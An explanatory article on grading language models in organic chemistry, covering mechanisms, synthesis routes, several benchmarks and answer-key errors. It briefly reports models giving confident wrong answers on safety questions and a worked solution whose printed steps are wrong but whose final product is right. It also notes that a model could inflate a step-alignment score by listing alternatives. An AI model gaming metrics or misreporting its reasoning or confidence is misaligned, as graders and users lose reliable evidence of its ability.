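# Evaluating language models on expert chemistry: how mechanistic explanations and synthesis plans are graded and compared

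## What does a good answer to a mechanism or synthesis question contain?

Researchers often test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on two kinds of expert chemistry question. A mechanism question asks why a reaction gives the product it gives, and a synthesis question asks how to make a particular molecule. A sound answer to either can take one line or several pages, and two chemists who agree on every fact would still word it differently, so researchers can't grade answers by matching them against a stored text. They use expert answer keys, step-by-step checks, rubrics (lists of separately checkable criteria) and blind comparisons, in which a chemist or another model picks the better of two answers. Each of these methods depends on a view of what a good answer contains.

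### Mechanisms and routes

A covalent bond is a pair of electrons that two atoms share, and a reaction rearranges those pairs. Teachers and most researchers who test language models use *mechanism* to mean the sequence of elementary steps, each a movement of electrons, that turns starting materials into products. The IUPAC Gold Book's *elementary reaction* (2025), an entry in the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry's dictionary, defines an elementary step as passing through a single transition state, the brief, high-energy arrangement of atoms between one species and the next. Chemists draw each step with curved arrows, whose tails mark where an electron pair starts and whose heads mark where it goes, a convention recorded in the IUPAC Gold Book's *curly arrows*. This makes some errors easy to see. For example, an arrow that starts at a bare proton is always wrong, because a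 bare proton has no electrons to give.

Many mechanisms involve intermediates, species that form in one step and are consumed in a later one. The IUPAC Gold Book's entry for *intermediate* adds that such a species must last appreciably longer than a molecular vibration, which distinguishes it from a transition state. A proposed intermediate has a definite structure, so a grader can check whether it could exist under the reaction conditions.

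The IUPAC Gold Book's *mechanism* (2025) defines the term more strictly than classroom usage does. A mechanism must include the structures and energies of intermediates and transition states, as completely as possible, and must agree with the reaction's rate and all other experimental data. A list of probable steps alone is only a "reaction sequence". The entry also allows that several alternative mechanisms may fit the evidence, so even this strict definition does not guarantee a single right answer. For many reactions, the evidence is also incomplete.

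Most mixtures can react in more than one way, so a good answer addresses selectivity. According to the IUPAC Gold Book, chemists use this term both for a reactant's preference for one partner or site over another and for the resulting ratio of products. An explanation that accounts for the product but ignores the competing products leaves out much of the answer.

Chemists plan a synthesis backwards, from product to starting material, which is called retrosynthesis. The chemist imagines cutting one bond in the target molecule, asks which reaction would form that bond, and repeats this on the pieces until they are all things a supplier sells. The resulting ordered set of reactions is a route. Bran, Neukomm and colleagues (2025), in *Chemical reasoning in LLMs unlocks steerable synthesis planning and reaction mechanism elucidation*, write that experts want each reaction to be high-yielding,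 selective and technically feasible, and that they also consider the order of the reactions, because early choices constrain later ones. For example, a sensitive chemical group may need a temporary cap to protect it from harsh steps, or may have to be added after them.

To carry out a route at the bench, a chemist also needs a protocol that gives the amounts, order of addition, temperature, work-up (separating the product from the rest of the mixture) and purification. Published methods can be very detailed. *Insight into the active site nature of zeolite H-BEA* (Vlasenko, Kochkin and colleagues, 2019), which describes making the ether used as the example below, reports the molar ratio of the two starting materials (1.5 to 1), the pressure (1.0 MPa, about ten atmospheres), the volume and grain size of the catalyst, the instrument that analysed the products, and the water content of the ethanol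 (4.43%).

To check any of this by computer, graders need molecules in a machine-readable form, usually SMILES, which writes a structure as a line of text. Letters stand for atoms, brackets open a branch, an equals sign marks a double bond, and most hydrogens are left out. Ethanol is CCO. One molecule can have several correct strings, so software has to convert them to a standard form before comparing them. CCOC(C)(C)C and CC(C)(C)OCC are the same ether read from opposite ends. A small error can also produce an impossible structure, as when another (C) is added to the ordinary compound CC(C)(C)Br, giving the central carbon five bonds, which carbon does not form.

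### Three qualities, and how they come apart

Graders of long chemistry answers look for three qualities, the most important of which is *correctness of reasoning*. In *oMeBench*, a benchmark of organic mechanisms, Xu and Zhang (2025) break this down into chemically valid intermediates, consistency between steps, and a coherent overall pathway. For example, if step two produces a positively charged species, step three must start from that species and account for every atom and electron.

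*Mechanistic depth* is how far the answer explains why each step happens and why competing steps do not. It is not the same as length. In *Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models*, Dang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a model write worked explanations as training data, asking for one or two sentences on an obvious step, such as a proton moving to a strong base, and a detailed analysis wherever pathways compete. A good examiner would probably mark on the same principle. The depth needed also depends on who is asking. "Acid catalyst" will satisfy most students, while Vlasenko and colleagues devoted a whole paper to which acid sites on one porous mineral are responsible for its activity, and traced it to the weak ones.

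*Protocol detail* is the bench information described above. It is most of what someone requesting a lab procedure wants, but an answer to a mechanism question may not need any.

An answer can be strong on one of these and poor on another. It may propose the right reagents for the wrong reason, or explain a reaction well without saying how to run it. It can also follow the required format and still get the chemistry wrong. *From Answers to States* (2026) separately scores a model's final answer, its adherence to a prescribed reasoning template, and the correctness of the steps inside that template. The template score is designed not to check the chemistry, so a high score shows only that the model followed the template.

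### One ether, three answers

Suppose a chemist asks three models how to prepare tert-butyl ethyl ether, an ordinary gasoline additive, and why the method works. An ether has an oxygen atom bonded to two carbon groups. Here one group is ethyl, a chain of two carbons, and the other is tert-butyl, in which the carbon attached to the oxygen is also bonded to three other carbons. Chemists call such a crowded carbon tertiary. They call a carbon bonded to only one other carbon, like the ethyl carbon attached to the oxygen, primary.

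Answer A:

> The target is an unsymmetrical ether, so the method of choice is the Williamson ether synthesis. Prepare sodium ethoxide in dry ethanol under nitrogen. Cool the solution, add one equivalent of tert-butyl bromide dropwise with stirring, then warm gently to complete the reaction. The ethoxide oxygen attacks the carbon bonded to bromine from the side opposite the bromine and expels bromide in a single SN2 step. Filter off the sodium bromide, wash the organic layer with water, dry it, and distil, collecting the ether at about 70 °C.

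Answer B:

> Potassium tert-butoxide plus bromoethane, kept cool. SN2 at the primary carbon.

Answer C:

> Add ethanol to isobutene with an acid catalyst. The acid puts a proton on the CH2 end of the double bond, which gives the tert-butyl cation. The oxygen of ethanol bonds to the cation, and loss of a proton gives the ether and returns the acid.

B and C work, but A mostly does not. The Williamson synthesis joins an alkoxide (an alcohol that has lost a proton) to a carbon that carries a halogen such as bromine. An ether has two carbon–oxygen bonds, and the planner can choose which one the reaction forms. Forming the bond to the ethyl group requires B's reagents, and forming the bond to the tert-butyl group requires A's. The joining step, SN2, needs the oxygen to reach the halogen-bearing carbon from the side opposite the halogen. In A that carbon is tertiary, and the three carbons attached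 to it block the way. Ethoxide is also a strong base, so it pulls a hydrogen off one of those three carbons instead, which starts an elimination. The electrons of that carbon–hydrogen bond form a double bond, bromide leaves, and the product is isobutene, an alkene.

According to Master Organic Chemistry's *The Williamson Ether Synthesis*, the reaction fails completely with tertiary halides and only alkenes form. Chemistry LibreTexts' *Preparing Ethers* gives the general rule, which is to pair the more hindered alkoxide with the less hindered halide. It illustrates the rule with the methyl analogue of this ether, where the reverse pairing yields 2-methylpropene (isobutene). Even a less crowded halide can give mostly alkene. Master Organic Chemistry's *Elimination Reactions* cites 1948 measurements in which 2-bromobutane, whose bromine sits on a carbon with two carbon neighbours, gave 82% alkene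 with ethoxide at 25 °C. Answer A's flask ends up containing isobutene and ethanol, the starting materials of answer C, but they will not combine in its strongly basic solution.

A's error doesn't show in its label or its equation. A and B can both be called a "Williamson ether synthesis", and both invoke SN2. In SMILES, A combines CC[O-] with CC(C)(C)Br, while B combines CC(C)(C)[O-] with CCBr. Both equations balance and, on paper, give CCOC(C)(C)C and a bromide ion, so a program that counted atoms or compared the stated product with the target would pass both. Dang and colleagues call name reactions "convenient but superficial labels", and in A the name fits the target but not the reagents. B's brevity is also a problem, because textbooks print nearly the same pairing and a model could produce it from memory.

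The question also has more than one correct answer. B and C are both correct, though they have no starting material in common and follow different mechanisms. B forms the ether in one elementary step, while C takes three and goes through the tert-butyl cation. A grader whose key listed only tert-butoxide and bromoethane would mark C wrong, although C is how industry makes the compound. *Research and Developments of Heterogeneous Catalytic Technologies*, a review of industrial catalysis, puts world production of this family of fuel ethers above 35 million tons and gives typical conditions of 60 to 90 °C and 1.5 to 2 MPa over beads of acidic resin. B is probably more convenient in a laboratory, since isobutene is a gas at room temperature.

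Reaction conditions affect both the correctness and the completeness of C. *Zeolites as Catalysts for Fuels Refining after Indirect Liquefaction Processes* explains that the addition is reversible and that lower temperature favours the ether. Heating speeds up the reaction but lowers the maximum yield of ether. A version of C that recommended a very high temperature would therefore give a poor yield, even with the right reagents and mechanism.

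Published answer keys can conflict with textbook rules. SATHEE's *Alcohols Phenols And Ethers Question 86*, from an Indian exam-preparation site, asks which of four reactions cannot make tert-butyl ethyl ether. The key picks A, so it accepts B, C and a fourth route that combines tert-butanol and ethanol with acid. LibreTexts, however, restricts the acid-catalysed joining of alcohols to primary ones, because secondary and tertiary alcohols lose water and turn into alkenes. A grader who applied that rule literally would reject a route that the exam accepts. The mechanism helps reconcile the two, because tert-butanol loses water to give isobutene, and isobutene with ethanol and acid is answer C. LibreTexts also describes a method that uses a mercury salt to add alcohols to alkenes. This should produce the same ether, though few chemists would choose mercury to make a gasoline additive.

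Set against the three qualities, the answers look like this.

| | Correctness of reasoning | Mechanistic depth | Protocol detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong: SN2 does not happen at a tertiary carbon, and the main product is isobutene | Describes the supposed step, ignores elimination | Order of addition, temperature, work-up, distillation |
| B | Right | One phrase | "Kept cool" |
| C | Right | Every step and the intermediate, but no reason why the proton goes to the CH2 end | None beyond the type of catalyst |

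A grader who knows no chemistry can judge the last column and guess at the middle one from the vocabulary, but cannot judge the first. Such a grader would easily prefer A, which names a reaction, explains it in complete sentences and reads like a procedure that someone has carried out. A also gives the correct boiling point for the ether, which makes the plan look checked. But A puts the bromine on the wrong partner, and noticing this requires knowing one fact about tertiary carbons.

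Looking up the answer may not help such a grader. Pearson, the textbook publisher, offers "verified" step-by-step guidance for a problem that uses exactly B's reagents, and it predicts ethene, an alkene, as the major product because bulky bases favour elimination. That general tendency is sound, but the Pearson steps apply it to a halide with very little crowding. Master Organic Chemistry also says to expect more elimination than usual from the bulky tert-butoxide, and recommends a low temperature to limit it, but says the ether synthesis should still work fairly well, which is consistent with SATHEE's key. The Pearson steps are orderly, confidently worded and easy to find, and a grader who relied on them would mark B wrong.

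## What do the known chemistry benchmarks measure?

Most chemistry benchmarks score answers without a grader, which avoids the risk that a grader is fooled or misinformed. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring rule. Usually, experts settle on one answer per question in advance, and a program compares the model's output with it. The stored answer may be a letter from a multiple-choice list, a number, or a molecule in SMILES. The method is inexpensive, anyone can repeat it, and it suits questions such as how many rings a molecule has. To fit a mechanism or a synthesis into this format, benchmark developers have to cut it down, and each team has done so differently.

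### ChemBench, an exam with a human baseline

ChemBench resembles a long university exam. In *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) took 1,039 of its 2,788 questions by hand from university exams, exercise sheets and question banks, and generated the rest semi-automatically, largely from chemical databases. All but 244 of the questions are multiple choice, and a partly correct answer counts as wrong. At least two scientists besides the original curator reviewed each question.

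A score of 50% on such a test could be impressive or poor, so the team also tested chemists, as the project's leader recalls in *Behind the ChemBench Paper* (Springer Nature Communities). Nineteen chemists answered a 236-question subset and could use web search and drawing software for part of it. The best model in the study, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored almost twice as high as the best chemist.

Of the 16 chemists who described their background, 13 were doctoral students and only two had gone beyond a first postdoctoral position. The chemists also had to answer questions on every branch of chemistry without skipping any, whereas working chemists specialise. The comparison is good evidence that the model knew more chemistry overall than any one volunteer, but it doesn't measure how the model would do against specialists in their own subjects.

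Scores also vary widely between kinds of question. On a sample of questions from a German certification exam on restricted chemicals, GPT-4 got 71% right and the chemists got 3%. But o1-preview got only 22% right when asked how many signals a molecule would show in a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum, a measurement that chemists use to work out structures. Atoms in equivalent positions share a signal, so the question tests whether the model can recognize a molecule's symmetry. The task was harder for the models than for the chemists, because the models got a SMILES string and the chemists got a drawing. Still, Mirza and colleagues found that the models did no worse on complicated molecules than on simple ones, which would be surprising if the models were working from the structure. They suspect that the models were relying on similarity to molecules in their training data.

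One ChemBench task tests whether models share chemists' preferences between molecules. In an earlier study, 35 medicinal chemists had chosen by feel which molecule in each pair they would rather pursue early in a drug search, and they agreed with each other reasonably well. Mirza and colleagues gave 1,000 of these pairs to the models, whose choices often matched the chemists' no better than random guessing would. Doing well on exam questions evidently did not mean that a model shared the chemists' preferences.

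The models were also poor judges of their own answers. They rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were of answering each question correctly. On questions about the safety of compounds, GPT-4 gave an average of 4.0 to the six it got wrong and 1.0 to the one it got right. Seven questions are too few to show much alone, but for several models the ratings had no useful relation to correctness across the whole test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better overall, though on hazard-label questions it was about equally confident when right (2.0) and when wrong (1.83). These models are now several generations old, so the numbers are more useful for showing what the test can detect than for judging current systems.

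### Choosing an answer and producing one

Multiple choice lets a model choose the right answer by ruling out the others. In the Indian exam question about tert-butyl ethyl ether, a student who remembers that tertiary halides give alkenes can earn the mark without understanding the other three reactions.

*Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) introduces ChemIQ, a test of 816 questions on organic molecules that require short written answers. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, got 50% to 57% right, while models without that training got 3% to 7%. The gap is much smaller on ChemBench, where the paper's appendix cites scores of 61% for GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, and 64% for o1, a reasoning model. ChemIQ's written-answer format probably explains only part of this difference. ChemIQ concentrates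 on understanding molecular structures, where extra thinking helps, while many ChemBench questions ask for facts that a model either has or lacks.

ChemCoTBench, introduced by Li, Cao and colleagues in *Beyond Chemical QA*, has 1,495 questions across 22 tasks, and many of the answers are molecules. A model may have to count the chemical groups in a molecule, add or remove one, alter a molecule to make it more soluble, or predict a reaction's product. Counting is scored by the average size of the error. For edits, a program checks whether the new molecule meets the instruction. Most reaction questions get two scores, one for an exact match with the reference molecule and one for similarity to it.

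Similarity scores compare molecules by their "fingerprints", which are lists of the fragments each molecule contains. The common Tanimoto measure divides the number of fragments that two molecules share by the number that appear in either. If one molecule has *a* fragments, the other has *b*, and they share *c*, the score is *c* / (*a* + *b* − *c*). Identical molecules score 1.

Similarity scores can make a weak model look better than it is. When Li and colleagues asked models for the main product of a reaction, Google's small Gemma 2 model gave the exact answer 1% of the time, but its answers had an average similarity of 0.55 to the correct product. Most reactions change only part of a molecule, so an answer close to the starting material will probably resemble the product too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best performer, gave the exact answer 73% of the time, with an average similarity of 0.87.

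Scores were much lower for retrosynthesis. Given a product and the reagents, the best model named the starting materials in the answer key 20% of the time. Working backwards is hard, but the scoring probably contributes too. More than one set of starting materials can sometimes fit the same product and reagents, as the two acid-catalysed routes to tert-butyl ethyl ether show. Exact-match scoring accepts only the pair in the key, so some of the 80% of answers marked wrong may be chemically valid.

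*CHEMSETS* combines existing benchmarks and some new machine-checkable tasks in one standard testing program, to fix problems in how chemistry-specific models were compared. Developers typically tested a new model only on the tasks they had trained it for, against models trained on different tasks. Some benchmarks also required unusual input or output tags, so a model could lose marks over formatting. When tested with CHEMSETS, the chemistry models generalised poorly beyond their training tasks, and recent general-purpose reasoning models with downloadable weights beat them.

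### ChemExplain and the question of why

A model can predict the right product for a bad reason and still get full marks on most of these questions. *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether a model can identify the reason. Each of its 1,180 multiple-choice questions gives a drawing of a molecule or reaction, an effect that chemists observed, and four possible explanations. Each explanation attributes the effect to a different part of the drawn structure, and the model has to pick the part most directly responsible.

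The team gives the example of a phenol, a compound with an OH group on a benzene-type ring, that resists oxidation. The right explanation is that bulky tert-butyl groups on the ring shield the OH from attack. The same crowding ruins answer A's Williamson synthesis.

Language models did most of the work of building the benchmark. The team started from about 5,000 papers in well-ranked journals and extracted 24,302 usable drawings. Software found text discussing 9,670 of them, but only 1,264 came with a passage that explained how the structure produced the effect. A chemist who checked 244 drawings by hand found nearly the same proportion, so the low number was not due to the software missing explanations. Chemistry papers mostly report procedures and results. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 turned the 1,264 passages into questions, and GPT-5.2 screened them for quality. The 1,180 that passed come from 383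 papers.

To write the wrong options, GPT-5.1 lists other features in the drawing and gives each one a chemically plausible explanation for the same effect. All four options must sound equally confident, so words such as "indirect" and "secondary" are banned because they might give away a wrong option. The model also writes the question without access to the correct feature or mechanism, so that the answer doesn't leak into the wording. To test whether this worked, Chen and colleagues removed the drawings and left everything else in place. The accuracy of three leading models fell from 74.0–78.5% to 20.5–24.5%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

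On the full test, GPT-5.4 scored 78.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.0%, differences too small to be meaningful. The best model with downloadable weights scored 58.8%. ChemVLM, a model specialized for chemistry, scored 34.0%, which fits the CHEMSETS finding.

Eight chemists, five of them faculty members, answered a 600-question subset and averaged 73.3%, with individual scores from 68.3% to 80.0%. GPT-5.4 scored 76.7% on the same questions. The overall scores suggest parity with experts, but the comparison changes when the results of one chemist, a specialist in organic and medicinal chemistry, are split by subject.

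| Questions | Chemist | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| In his field (340) | 94.1% | 70.6% |
| Outside his field (260) | 42.3% | 84.6% |
| All (600) | 71.7% | 76.7% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 matches chemists through breadth but has not caught up with a specialist at deciding which feature matters. The chemist himself marked which questions lay outside his field as he answered them, so he may have been more likely to put hard questions in that category, which weakens the comparison. The gap is large enough that some of it is probably real, but it is based on one person.

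GPT-5.4 got 140 of the 600 questions wrong. A chemistry professor classified each error by reading the model's written reasoning. In 10 cases the model had misread the drawing, and in 30 it lacked the relevant chemical knowledge. In the other 100 (71.4%), it had identified the right features and had the relevant knowledge but attributed the effect to the wrong feature. Three other chemists repeated the classification for all three models analysed and agreed on 96.5% of cases.

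The team also tested the error categories directly, which gives better evidence than sorting alone because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. When they gave GPT-5.4 accurate descriptions of the drawn features and asked again, it corrected 80% of its misreadings, compared with 20% when they only repeated the question. Most attribution errors remained even when the model had both the descriptions and the relevant chemistry.

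The same specialist correctly answered 100 of the 140 questions the model got wrong (71%) and 330 of the 460 it got right (72%). The questions the model missed were therefore not especially easy or hard for him, and the two mostly missed different questions.

The answer key is fairly reliable. The eight chemists answered before seeing the source papers, and their most popular choice matched the stored answer on 99.7% of the 600 questions. At least five of them chose the stored answer on 94.0%, but all eight agreed on only 50 questions. Which feature is "most directly responsible" is a matter of judgement when several contribute, so a model that disagrees with the key will sometimes agree with a competent chemist.

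### Where scores stand in late 2026

The newest figures come from the system cards that AI companies publish with their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, includes an organic chemistry evaluation in which models work out structures from spectra, design multi-step syntheses, predict products and read drawings of molecules. Mythos 5.1 scored 69.2%, ahead of two other Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 (65.7%) and Claude Mythos 5 (64.3%). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (45.9%), Claude Sonnet 5 (43.7%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (43.2%) scored much lower. Anthropic has since released a newer generation, which it presented on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

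The 69.2% score is hard to interpret. Anthropic had recently added harder problems recommended by chemists, and it revised some scores after outside experts commented, so even its own earlier figures are not quite comparable. Claude could also run code during the test, while most models tested on ChemBench could not. The percentage combines four quite different skills, and Anthropic does not specify in its card how it grades a proposed synthesis when several routes may be valid. Claude's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is wide, but Anthropic built and ran the test itself.

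Safety filters also complicate public tests. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, outside testers of Claude Fable 5 found that Anthropic's own apps passed flagged questions to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, while the same questions sent through the API were refused. Testers then had to either retry on Opus 4.8 or record a failure, and the two choices measure different things. In earlier chemistry tests, Mirza and colleagues mention that models refused questions about cyanides, and they think these refusals slightly lowered some models' ChemBench scores.

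### What a stored answer leaves out

ChemCoTBench is intended to test step-by-step reasoning, but its scores depend on the final output. A worked example printed by Li and colleagues shows how errors in the steps can go unpenalised. In this standard teaching reaction, benzene and chloroethane combine over aluminium chloride to give ethylbenzene. The printed steps instead locate a CH3 group on "chloromethane", a different compound, and have benzene attack a methyl cation, which would give toluene, one carbon short. The last line still gives ethylbenzene, the correct product, so an exact-match scorer would award full marks.

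The example comes from a description of how the team had models draft worked solutions and chemists check them. The chemists, 13 doctoral students, checked whether the groups, molecules and reactions were named correctly, which is narrower than checking whether each step follows from the one before.

ChemCoTBench's questions about reaction conditions also leave out practical detail. They ask for catalysts, solvents and reagents but not the rest of the protocol, so a model could score perfectly and still be unable to write a usable procedure. A model could also score zero for proposing a different solvent that works just as well. The best model matched the stored conditions 23% of the time, but exact-match scoring doesn't measure how many of its other answers would have worked in the lab.

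ChemExplain comes closer to testing reasoning than the others because the correct answer is a reason. But recognising a good explanation among four is easier than writing one, and grading doesn't require checking the model's own account of the steps. Other tests address these gaps. For example, oMeBench and FukuyamaBench examine the steps of a mechanism, and FrontierScience uses rubrics to grade open-ended answers.

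### When the key is wrong

All of this assumes that the stored answer is right. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, tested that assumption on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions across many subjects. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse ran its literature-searching agent on the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions and brought in independent experts. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

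In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, a discussion thread about the audit, Metacelsus quotes a chemistry item that asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, so a chemist who answered radon would be marked wrong. Physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, each of which decayed in about a millisecond, and theorists expect that in bulk it would be a solid.

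Such errors limit the score that correct answers can earn. If 29% of the keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 71%. The errors also shrink the differences between models. Two models that answered 90% and 70% of the questions correctly would score about 64% and 50%, a gap of 14 points instead of 20. Worse, a model that repeats the question writer's mistake or was trained on the key gains marks for wrong answers.

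The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. The selection process probably also raised the share of wrong answers, because the organisers wanted questions that the leading models of the day would fail. Suppose that 1,000 questions come in, 50 of them with wrong answer keys, and that the models can answer 80% of the sound ones. Keeping only the questions that the models are marked as failing leaves 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 bad ones, which raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to about 21%.

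The 30% figure is open to dispute because much of the audit relied on an AI agent and published papers can be wrong. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the exam, checked a health-focused subset itself and found an 18% error rate. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its vetting. ChemExplain's blind vote is another way to catch such errors before a benchmark is released, since chemists who have not seen an incorrect answer key will rarely agree on its answer.

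## How is a proposed mechanism checked step by step?

A model can reach the right product through impossible steps, as in the ethylbenzene solution from ChemCoTBench. To catch such errors, researchers ask models to write the structure formed in each step as SMILES and check each structure with software. Some checks need no answer key. For example, a step that loses an atom is wrong in any reaction. Other checks compare the answer with a reference mechanism. *From Answers to States* scores the two kinds separately, but notes that the reference does not cover every valid explanation.

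Answer C from the first section, which makes tert-butyl ethyl ether from isobutene and ethanol with an acid catalyst, shows how the checks work. In the SMILES below, square brackets enclose a charged atom and its hydrogens, so [H+] is a bare proton. Valence electrons are the outer electrons that form bonds.

| Step | What happens | Species present | Total charge | Valence electrons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
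| Start | | CC(C)=C, CCO, [H+] | +1 | 44 |
| 1 | The double bond takes up the proton | C[C+](C)C, CCO | +1 | 44 |
| 2 | Ethanol's oxygen bonds to the cation | CC[OH+]C(C)(C)C | +1 | 44 |
| 3 | The oxygen loses its proton | CCOC(C)(C)C, [H+] | +1 | 44 |

### Checks that need no answer key

The simplest check is whether each structure, written as a text string, describes a possible molecule. RDKit, a free chemistry toolkit, rejects strings that give carbon five bonds or open a ring without closing it. Passing is weak evidence that a mechanism is right. *Enhancing Multi-Step Chemical Mechanism Prediction with Graph-Guided Preference Data* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChemMechQA, a test built from reported reactions. On this test, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote valid structures 95% of the time but matched the full reference mechanism for only 5% of reactions. Some wrong structures also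 pass. Dang and colleagues found a palladium compound in ChemCoTBench with one hydrogen too many on a phosphorus atom. Phosphorus can form five bonds, so a parser would probably accept the structure.

The next check is that each step conserves atoms, charge and electrons, as in the table above. If a model goes straight from the cation and ethanol to the ether and omits the proton, the left side has 15 hydrogens and a charge of +1, while the right side has 14 hydrogens and no charge. The electron count is 44 on both sides, so a program that counted only electrons would miss the error.

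Models often break these rules when they write products as free text. *Electron flow matching for generative reaction mechanism prediction obeying conservation laws* (Joung, Fong and colleagues, 2025) describes a specialised text-generating model trained on more than a million balanced steps. Only 31.4% of its predictions kept all the atoms heavier than hydrogen, and only 14.3% also kept the protons and electrons.

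Their own model, FlowER, can't make this mistake because it works on a table of electrons with a row and a column for each atom. The cell where two atoms meet holds the number of bonds between them, and the cell where an atom meets itself holds its number of unshared electrons. When ethanol's oxygen bonds to the tert-butyl cation, the oxygen's own cell falls from 4 to 2, and the two cells where oxygen meets carbon rise from 0 to 1. FlowER only predicts changes that add up to zero, so no electrons appear or vanish. It can still put too many bonds on an atom, and about 5% of its structures are invalid.

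Neukomm, Jončev and Schwaller (2025), in *Teaching Language Models Mechanistic Explainability Through MechSMILES*, get the same guarantee by having the model write the curved arrows instead of the products. Their text format has three kinds of arrow: a lone pair attacks an atom, a bond breaks and leaves its electrons on one of its atoms, or a bond's electrons attack a third atom. The ether mechanism uses each kind once. The double bond attacks the proton, the oxygen's lone pair attacks the cation, and the oxygen–hydrogen bond breaks. Software works out the structure that results from each arrow, so the model cannot lose an atom.

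Obeying these rules doesn't make a step chemically plausible. In one reduction that Neukomm and colleagues examined, more than 1,000 arrow moves were legal from the starting state, but only a small fraction made chemical sense. Failing to find any legal pathway, however, can reveal an error in the recorded reaction. When they had a model search for mechanisms for a published synthesis route, it found one for every reaction except the last. The original patent had given a compound a name that broke the IUPAC rules, which had probably led a name-reading program to draw the wrong molecule. With the structure corrected, the model readily found a simple mechanism.

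Counting atoms also doesn't show which atom went where. Acid can make the same ether from tert-butanol and ethanol, which have one oxygen each. One of these oxygens leaves as water, and in the usual mechanism it is tert-butanol's. An answer that expelled ethanol's oxygen instead would still balance and end with the same SMILES. Atom mapping reveals the difference by giving each atom a number that it keeps throughout the reaction.

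Many mapping tools number only the heavier atoms, but Neukomm and colleagues also number the hydrogens. The product can depend on which hydrogen reacts. For example, a base can turn 2-bromobutane into either of two alkenes, depending on which of the two carbons next to the bromine-bearing carbon loses a hydrogen.

### Comparing a mechanism with a reference

A mechanism can pass all these checks and still be wrong, so most benchmarks also compare it with a reference. Xu and Zhang built oMeBench for this purpose. Its test set, oMe-Gold, contains 196 reactions with 858 steps, taken from textbooks and reaction databases. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the reactions, and experts then corrected 189 of the 196 entries by hand.

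The four annotators were chemistry students who had won chemistry competition prizes, including two Chemistry Olympiad gold medallists. Two of them labelled each reaction independently, and a third helped settle disagreements. Their agreement on reaction types was 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A larger set, oMe-Silver, has 2,508 reactions with 10,619 steps. Gemini generated it by swapping side groups in general templates. Xu and Zhang use it mainly for training because these reactions may not have been confirmed in the literature.

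In the test, a model gets the reactants, the product and the conditions. For each step it must write the intermediate and choose one of 30 labels, such as "nucleophilic addition". The scoring method, oMeS, first matches predicted steps to reference steps using the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to line up DNA or protein sequences that have gaps. If a model starts the ether mechanism by moving the acid's proton onto ethanol, a reasonable step that the reference omits, comparing steps by position would mark everything wrong. The algorithm instead treats the added step as an extra and lines up the rest.

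After alignment, the strict score is:

oMeS-total = Σₖ *w*ₖ × [*t*ₖ = *t̂*ₖ] × [*I*ₖ = *Î*ₖ]

Here *k* indexes the reference steps, *w* is a step's weight, *t* its label and *I* its intermediate. Hats mark the model's versions. Each square bracket equals 1 if the model's version matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't, so the model gets a step's weight only when both the label and the structure are right. The weights add up to 1. The second score, oMeS-partial, replaces the last bracket with the Tanimoto similarity of the two structures if it is at least 0.60, and with 0 otherwise.

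Harder kinds of step get higher weights. A proton transfer starts at 1.0, an addition at 2.0 and a pericyclic step, in which electrons move around a ring all at once, at 4.0, and these values are then adjusted slightly. Under the published rules, the first two steps of the ether mechanism are additions worth 2.2 each, and the final proton transfer is worth 0.81. Dividing each value by the total of 5.21 gives weights of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. These are approximate, since the weights in Xu and Zhang's sample entry differ slightly from what the rules give.

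Suppose a model merges the last two steps. It writes the tert-butyl cation, then goes straight to the finished ether and labels that step a nucleophilic addition. Many chemists would draw it this way on a whiteboard. A scorer that required the full sequence would give this answer zero, but oMeS-total gives it 0.42, all for the first step.

Partial credit does not help here. The usual fingerprint uses fragments that reach up to two bonds from each atom. The ether and its protonated form have 12 fragments each and share 5, so their similarity is 5 / (12 + 12 − 5) = 0.26, well below the threshold. In a large drug-like molecule, the same missing proton would change a much smaller share of the fragments, and the answer could earn most of the credit. Partial credit therefore depends on the size of the molecule as well as the size of the mistake.

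A correct step can also be marked wrong because of its label. Adding a proton to an alkene fits the benchmark's definition of electrophilic addition, but it could also be labeled a proton transfer. If the reference uses the first label and the model the second, the model gets no credit for the step even though its structure is right, and the merged answer's score falls from 0.42 to zero. Extra steps lower the score by only a millionth of a point, enough to break ties. This barely penalizes a wordy but correct answer, but a model could also gain by listing several alternatives and relying on the alignment to pick out the right one.

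In the 2026 revision of oMeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on oMeS-total, with 47.6 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.5 with 42.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with 41.4. GPT-5 had scored 23.6. Partial credit added less than four points to Gemini's score, so near misses explain little of the shortfall. Gemini scored 71.5 on the easy reactions and 32.6 on the hard ones.

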